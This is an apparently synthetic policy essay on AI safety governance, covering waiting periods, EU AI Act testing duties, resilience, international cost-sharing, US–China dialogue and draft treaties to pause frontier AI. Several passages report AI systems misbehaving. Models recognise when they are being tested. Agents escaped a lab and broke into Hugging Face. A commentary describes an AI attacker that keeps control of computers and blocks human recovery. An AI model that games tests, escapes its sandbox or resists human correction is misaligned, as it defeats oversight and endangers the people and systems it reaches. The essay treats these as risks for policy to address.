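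The second case probably exaggerates the harm of waiting, since it assumes that death rates halve as soon as people adopt AI, when new drugs would still need years of clinical trials. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and acknowledges that many people disagree. Anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is worse should accept a longer delay. Amodei's waiting period would also do less harm than an equally long delay to all use of AI, because customers could use each new model while its developer waited.

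Giving more weight to future people can strengthen the case for caution or the case for going ahead with AI. In Jones's scenario where AI makes people unimaginably rich at once and γ is 2, discounting the future less lowers the highest acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if lives stay the same length, because more is at stake. If AI also halves death rates, discounting less raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. The medical benefits of AI are therefore as important to this argument as the size of the risk, but much less work has gone into estimating how soon they would come.

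### Turning research into requirements

The European Union's AI Act shows how a law can make developers use research. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. They must also test the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

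The phrase "state of the art" lets the requirement change as the science does. If researchers publish a better test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and other laboratories confirm that the test works, it can become part of the code of practice that providers may follow to show compliance, or of a later European standard. A provider still using an older, easier test would then find it hard to argue that its methods were state of the art.

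Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, so it has a strong reason to run a test that costs €5 million.

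American practice in the summer of 2026 was much less predictable. Nolan reports that the Trump administration restricted frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic's newest models were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. If the government does not publish its tests, researchers cannot improve them and developers cannot prepare for them.

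The European law exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, when the risk of losing control may be greatest. This exemption may leave out systems that a company uses only internally. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Amodei's plan would cover such systems, because companies would have to assess the risks before training a model or using it internally.

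Liability can also, in effect, require developers to use the safeguards that research produces. If a court asks whether a developer took reasonable care, ignoring a published, affordable safeguard is evidence that it did not. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei, unlike Sacks, wants regulation as well as liability. Liability alone is too weak here because no company could pay for the damage from a global catastrophe.

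### Where a pass mark would be premature

The British cyber tests show why it would be difficult for a regulator to use a simple pass mark to decide whether a model can go on sale. A rule that approved models with fewer than 5 successes in 10 attempts would have blocked Mythos Preview, which had 6, and approved GPT-5.5, which had 3. But with only ten attempts each, Mythos Preview's true success rate could be anywhere from 26% to 88%, and GPT-5.5's from 7% to 65%, at the 95% confidence level.

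More attempts would narrow these ranges, but the regulator still would not know what success rate is too dangerous, because nobody has established how results on a simulated network translate into damage to real ones. Test results for misaligned behaviour are even harder to interpret, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. One Google DeepMind researcher who signed the July letter said developers can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will "keep behaving well when it matters".

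A regulator can still hold a model back because of a bad test result, but should not guarantee approval for a good one. If a model gives working instructions for a weapon, that is good evidence of danger, whereas a model that gives none might do so if asked better questions. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have developers across the industry pause together when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that a developer should pause if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

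Such a rule gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly, so outsiders should run some of the tests. Developers should also have to disclose how many attempts the testers made, what tools the model had, and whether it showed signs of recognising that it was being tested. These disclosures don't require agreement on a pass mark, and they would give researchers the data to work towards one.

### Defences that work whichever model causes the harm

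Testing and pacing work only on developers who comply, whereas resilience also protects people from those who do not. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so safety cannot depend on aligning every model or restricting access to dangerous ones. The narrow gap between closed and open-weight models supports this expectation.

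Suppose, for example, that attackers using AI need two days to exploit a newly announced software flaw, and a hospital takes 30 days to install the fix. The attackers have 28 days to get in, whichever AI model they use. Installing the fix within three days would cut this to one day. Constantin reports that Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, which suggests that even a well-funded technology company may have a lot of repair work to do.

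Early detection of pathogens also works whatever their origin. If infections double every three days, detecting an outbreak 12 days sooner means catching it when a sixteenth as many people are infected.

Whether resilience is the most neglected defence depends on what counts as resilience. Britain's October package gave more to biological and cyber defence than to its AI Security Institute, and companies buy ordinary security for reasons unrelated to AI catastrophe. Narayanan also concluded, in the slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, that on preparations for catastrophic risk "we have work to do but we're on track". The claim of neglect is more convincing for services that cannot afford better defences, such as small hospitals and local water companies.

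The main objection is that resilience may fail against loss of control. Nate Soares argues, in a commentary that Mowshowitz quotes, that human security measures would be futile once AI was rapidly improving itself. Even a defence that stops 99.9% of attacks has a 63% chance of failing at least once if copies of an AI system make 1,000 independent attempts. A more basic problem is that resilience relies on recovery. People can restore backups and repair the damage after a criminal attack, but they could not do this if an AI attacker kept control of the computers, or if it anticipated their response and blocked it.

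Soares's argument is strongest for a system that is far more capable than its opponents. Earlier failures are more likely to resemble the break-in at Hugging Face, where ordinary defences worked. Kapoor and colleagues also think results on checkable tasks overstate how close AI is to improving itself without help. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. Resilience can therefore delay loss of control, but a government that relied on it alone would be unprotected if a system became too capable for those defences.

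### Which measures can start now

Resilience needs the least new research because governments already know how to monitor wastewater and install security fixes faster. They can start before anyone settles how likely a catastrophe is. Incident reporting can also start now, and it makes research more useful by showing which failures happen outside the laboratory.

A waiting period needs better measurement first, because regulators have to tell whether a new model is much more capable than the last one and whether a company is secretly using it for research. Even with unusually close access to Anthropic, METR could estimate the speed-up in AI progress only within a wide range. How much a given wait delays the next model depends heavily on that speed-up, so an agency could not yet choose the length with much confidence. The agency could start with Amodei's 60 days and adjust as evaluators inside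 the companies learned more. A slowdown across several countries would also need ways to verify it.

Binding pass marks should come last, because they depend on tests that models cannot recognise and on evidence that connects scores to real harm.

Mandatory testing makes safety research more useful by guaranteeing that someone will use it, while pacing helps only if someone uses the extra time well. If a company waits 90 days but its best test takes six months, the wait will end before the result arrives. Funders should therefore favour tests that fit within the waiting period, and regulators should be able to extend that period when a test finds a problem that developers do not yet know how to fix.

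## Cooperation between countries

A waiting period in one country does not slow down developers in another. Safety research benefits other countries more easily, because a method that keeps AI agents inside a sandbox works equally well anywhere. A global catastrophe would also reach every country, so all of them gain when one pays for prevention. This is the main reason for calling AI safety a global priority, and it is also why each government is tempted to let others pay.

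### Splitting the bill

Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the chance of a global catastrophe over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious assumptions, the cut is worth $646 billion to Americans, so the United States would lose $354 billion by paying for it alone. If it formed a coalition with other countries whose people valued the cut at another $646 billion in total, the United States and its partners could each pay half the cost, $500 billion, and each side would gain $146 billion overall.

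The temptation to let others pay depends on how much the measure costs. At $1 trillion, neither side gains by refusing to contribute, because the measure would then not happen. At $400 billion, either side would benefit even if it paid the full cost, but it would benefit more if the other side paid, so both may wait.

In a large coalition, each country is again tempted to let the others pay, even for expensive measures. Suppose twenty countries each gain $100 billion from the $1 trillion measure and each pay $50 billion. If one drops out, the other nineteen can cover its share for about $2.6 billion each and still gain nearly twice what they pay. The country that left saves $50 billion and still gains its full $100 billion.

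### What kind of public good it is

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* in 2025. The paper, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Chinese and Western institutions, considers whether AI safety can be treated as a public good. Economists call something a global public good if one country's use leaves no less for the others and no country can be shut out. A stable climate meets both conditions. Ocean fish fail the first, because a fish that one fleet catches is gone, and satellite networks fail the second, because the operator can refuse access.

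A low risk of AI catastrophe meets both conditions, but much of what produces it does not. Chips, money and skilled researchers are scarce and can be withheld. Findings usually spread because researchers tend to publish openly, but a company can patent a safety method or keep it as a trade secret. A government may also have good reason to keep a finding secret, for instance if it describes an unrepaired weakness that attackers could use.

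Cooperation is also difficult because a country that shares its safety methods may be sharing part of its technological lead. This capability spillover is part of what Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". They also worry about the political effects of the label. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that create most of the risk may feel less responsible for it, and companies may do less research if they expect to have to give it away. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules will keep them from using AI for development. Climate negotiators responded to the same suspicion with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which rich countries carry more of the burden.

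The part of the paper most useful to a budget official explains how countries' contributions combine, which differs between public goods. Sometimes one success is enough. If one country finds a way to prove that an AI system will stay within its limits, every country can use the proof. Sometimes the outcome depends on the country that does the least, as when one country lets developers run dangerous systems without monitoring. Sometimes the total contribution matters, as with common standards, which fail if developers can move to a country that ignores them.

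Most research is of the first kind, so a large country has little excuse for postponing its own research budget until others agree to contribute. Governments need one another most for getting every developer to use the results, which is a weakest-member problem.

### What governments have built so far

Cooperation between governments has gone furthest in describing the risks of AI. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30 countries, including the United States and China, took part in the interim scientific report of May 2024, as did the EU and the UN. That report grew into the *International AI Safety Report*. The series gives governments a common set of facts but does not oblige anyone to act.

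The UN decided in 2025 to set up a scientific panel of its own and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), by the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. The UN advisory body that had recommended a panel wanted a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, which overlaps a good deal with the existing report. A UN mandate may carry more weight with countries that had no part in that report. It also gives governments more opportunity to interfere, and Bucknall and colleagues warn that political pressure can distort such reviews.

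Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the American government launched in November 2024, carried out a pilot round of joint tests with evaluation software from Britain and Singapore. The British and American institutes also tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release. Joint tests save each institute from repeating the others' work, and they bring in people who can judge a model's answers in their own languages. But the network cannot give its members access to models, and Britain's membership did not help when the White House delayed British tests in September 2026.

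A joint laboratory remains a proposal. Its supporters usually compare it to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where countries share machines that few could afford alone. Some want it to build advanced AI itself, so that countries don't have to race each other. Bucknall and colleagues discuss a more modest version, a shared computer cluster for safety research, which could also test ways to verify how countries use their chips. However, projects that share costs can still be slow. ITER, the international fusion project, is nine years behind schedule, and private companies may overtake it. An AI laboratory that opened even two years late would have designed its machines and research programme for models that nobody used any more. A network of existing laboratories with a common grant fund would be less impressive but could start much sooner.

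The newest proposal came on 30 November 2026, when Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 suits such a compact better than a group of allies would, because it includes both the United States and China. But no country has signed anything, and the four headings do not include research funding.

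### Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first dedicated dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026 ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*, but the two governments announced regular talks and a channel for reporting incidents to each other.

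The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two names mean the same thing, because "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next meeting that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

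The meeting took place in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Trump said that the leaders had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent said they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America pointed out that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

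The incident channel could be useful even if the talks achieve nothing else. If an agent escaped from an American laboratory, as OpenAI's models did in July, and broke into a Chinese company, officials in Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government. A prompt warning could prevent a dangerous response. However, the public statements do not specify who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

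A government also can't pass on a warning about an incident it hasn't heard of. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed the preparations of 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses. Requiring companies to report incidents at home would make the channel more valuable, and a government can do this without other countries' agreement.

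### Research that rivals can share

Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans were safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

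Bucknall and colleagues look for areas of AI safety with the same two features. They consider four dangers of joint work: it could advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let a rival do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The table summarises how these dangers apply to four areas.

| Area | Example of joint work | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about chips and data-centre security; a rival hides a backdoor |
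| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | A country shapes the standard to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Running a shared computing cluster | A rival uses the machines for other work or tampers with them |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks | Testers reveal secrets, or techniques that make models perform better |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols the easier areas, though they do not rule out the other two. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Verification can confirm a claim without revealing anything else. Countries that joined the Open Skies Treaty, for example, let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. The risk of backdoors in verification software is harder to remove. They suggest developing the software in public and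 paying outsiders to find flaws.

Officials should approve joint safety research by project rather than by field, because the risk of sharing varies within each field. A test for false or biased content reveals little that a rival could use, while a good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons shows a rival what to aim for. Even simple testing techniques can improve a model's abilities. Researchers once found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers, and a tester who shared a similar discovery today would be giving a rival a capability advance.

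Scientists already cooperate across borders without waiting for their governments. China has been the most frequent partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, when it overtook Britain, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Governments could support more of this work at little cost by funding safer topics and telling universities clearly which topics to avoid.

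### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Some researchers want countries to stop the most dangerous AI work altogether. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty to do this. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, and believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first governing council. The halt could last for decades, until alignment researchers had years of proven success.

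The draft treaty prohibits any training run that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs are unrestricted. People could keep using existing models. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow.

A limit on computing power would not be effective for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to train models with less. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without permission. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect, but it allows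 specialised applications such as self-driving cars.

The ban would probably also restrict some safety research. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, so a team with a new way of making models safer would need permission to try it at that scale. Cautious officials might refuse because of capability spillover. To make a treaty workable, the countries would have to fund a quick, well-staffed process for approving such experiments.

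To verify compliance, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need constant physical access until engineers developed tamper-proof monitoring on the chips themselves. Checking the research ban would be harder, because a new algorithm can fit in a notebook. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

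They admit that the treaty would deprive the world of useful technology, give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets and create powers that governments could abuse. They reply to each objection that superintelligence would be worse. For example, it might leave a handful of people in control of everything, which they consider a greater threat to freedom than inspectors in data centres. The reply is reasonable for someone who shares their view of the danger, but a government that accepts only the low estimate of the risk has no reason to accept these drawbacks. They also accept that the political will does not exist yet, and suggest starting with measures that build confidence.

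Advocates of such treaties do not agree on the details either. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Only four set a limit for training runs, and those limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. If efficiency triples each year, that thousandfold gap amounts to more than six years of progress.

### How long an agreement could last

The nearest precedent is START, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), it ran for 15 years, and either country could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. An AI agreement might not last nearly as long, because the means of breaking it keep growing.

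Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind that agree to pause for 36 months. Both keep adding chips, so their computing power doubles every six months while their best models stay the same. If the follower cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up rather than six, because about four-fifths of its earlier progress came from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has less to copy as the gap closes. If it cheats after two years, it has 16 times the computing power and needs only 5.7 months. The visible gap is the same, but the leader has less than half as long to respond. The follower could then catch up before a START-style notice period expired, so a government planning to leave would have little reason to give notice.

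Inspections can still deter cheating without catching every cheat. In Gan's example, each country values the pause at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1. If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheat ends up in a race. With a chance *p* of timely discovery, cheating is not worthwhile as long as:

3.2 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* ≤ 2.5

This holds when *p* is at least 32%. But as the time to respond shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep *p* that high, which makes inspections more expensive. Each country gains 1.5 more from the pause than from a race, so the agreement collapses once the necessary inspections cost a country more than 1.5. The table shows when that happens.

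| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| The injured country needs a month to restart | 14.8 |
| Both do equal safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never starts |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never starts |

If inspections cost half as much, the agreement in effect lasts for the whole pause, because a follower that cheated after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

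Safety research can also help countries keep to an agreement to pause AI development, which gives governments another reason to fund it. If two countries in a pause both fund research that makes it safer, both gain more by staying in it, so they are less tempted to cheat and more willing to pay for inspections. A treaty that also froze safety research would lose this advantage.

The months are only illustrative, since Gan chose the values that each country puts on peace, cheating and racing. With the much higher risks in the scenario the model is based on, an agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let a cheater win than resume racing, so its threat to resume would deter nobody. Gan also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a decisive loss, although in the main example the leader still reaches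 the most advanced AI first. Regardless of these choices, the time to respond to a violation shrinks as long as chips accumulate during a pause. Scher and colleagues note that dismantling existing chips would lengthen this time, perhaps to a decade or more, but they would keep the chips so that people can continue using today's AI.

### Cheating and losing the lead

The fear that a rival will cheat is a strong objection to a pause but a weak one to shared research. If China used American safety methods and gave nothing back, the methods would still make Chinese systems less dangerous to Americans. But a country that pauses while its rival secretly carries on may never recover what it loses. Deterrence doesn't fully answer this fear. Inspections just good enough to deter a rational government would miss about two-thirds of actual attempts to cheat, and a government that overrated its chances,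 or cared more about winning than the model assumes, might try anyway.

Slowing down without an agreement can also be dangerous. Gan tests a rule much like Amodei's waiting period. It lowers the risk from the leader's own systems from 75% to 68%, but raises the world's total risk from 80% to 87% when the follower is racing. The rule slows the leader most at the end, when systems are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up. An early 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts the total risk to 29%. Both results rest on the strong assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, but they still give governments reason to consider when their rules would slow developers and how far behind the nearest rival is.

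The other common objection is that cooperation gives away an advantage. This objection is strongest for methods that make AI more reliable, since a rival can use a reliable agent in its army or factories, and weak for incident warnings or a shared definition of an incident. Governments can also protect a lead while they share safety work. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the leader's ideas reach the follower lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15. Better security at American laboratories would therefore make cooperation less risky.

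Inspections create a harder problem. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a country, and Gan acknowledges that the model leaves out this danger. An inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn how to sabotage it. Technical work could reduce the problem, for instance by developing devices that report only how much computing a chip has done. Such devices are at an early stage, and countries would need to test them for years before trusting them. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on nuclear verification, and the results helped later arms control agreements. Research on AI verification could likewise begin with an ordinary grant, before countries agree to a treaty.
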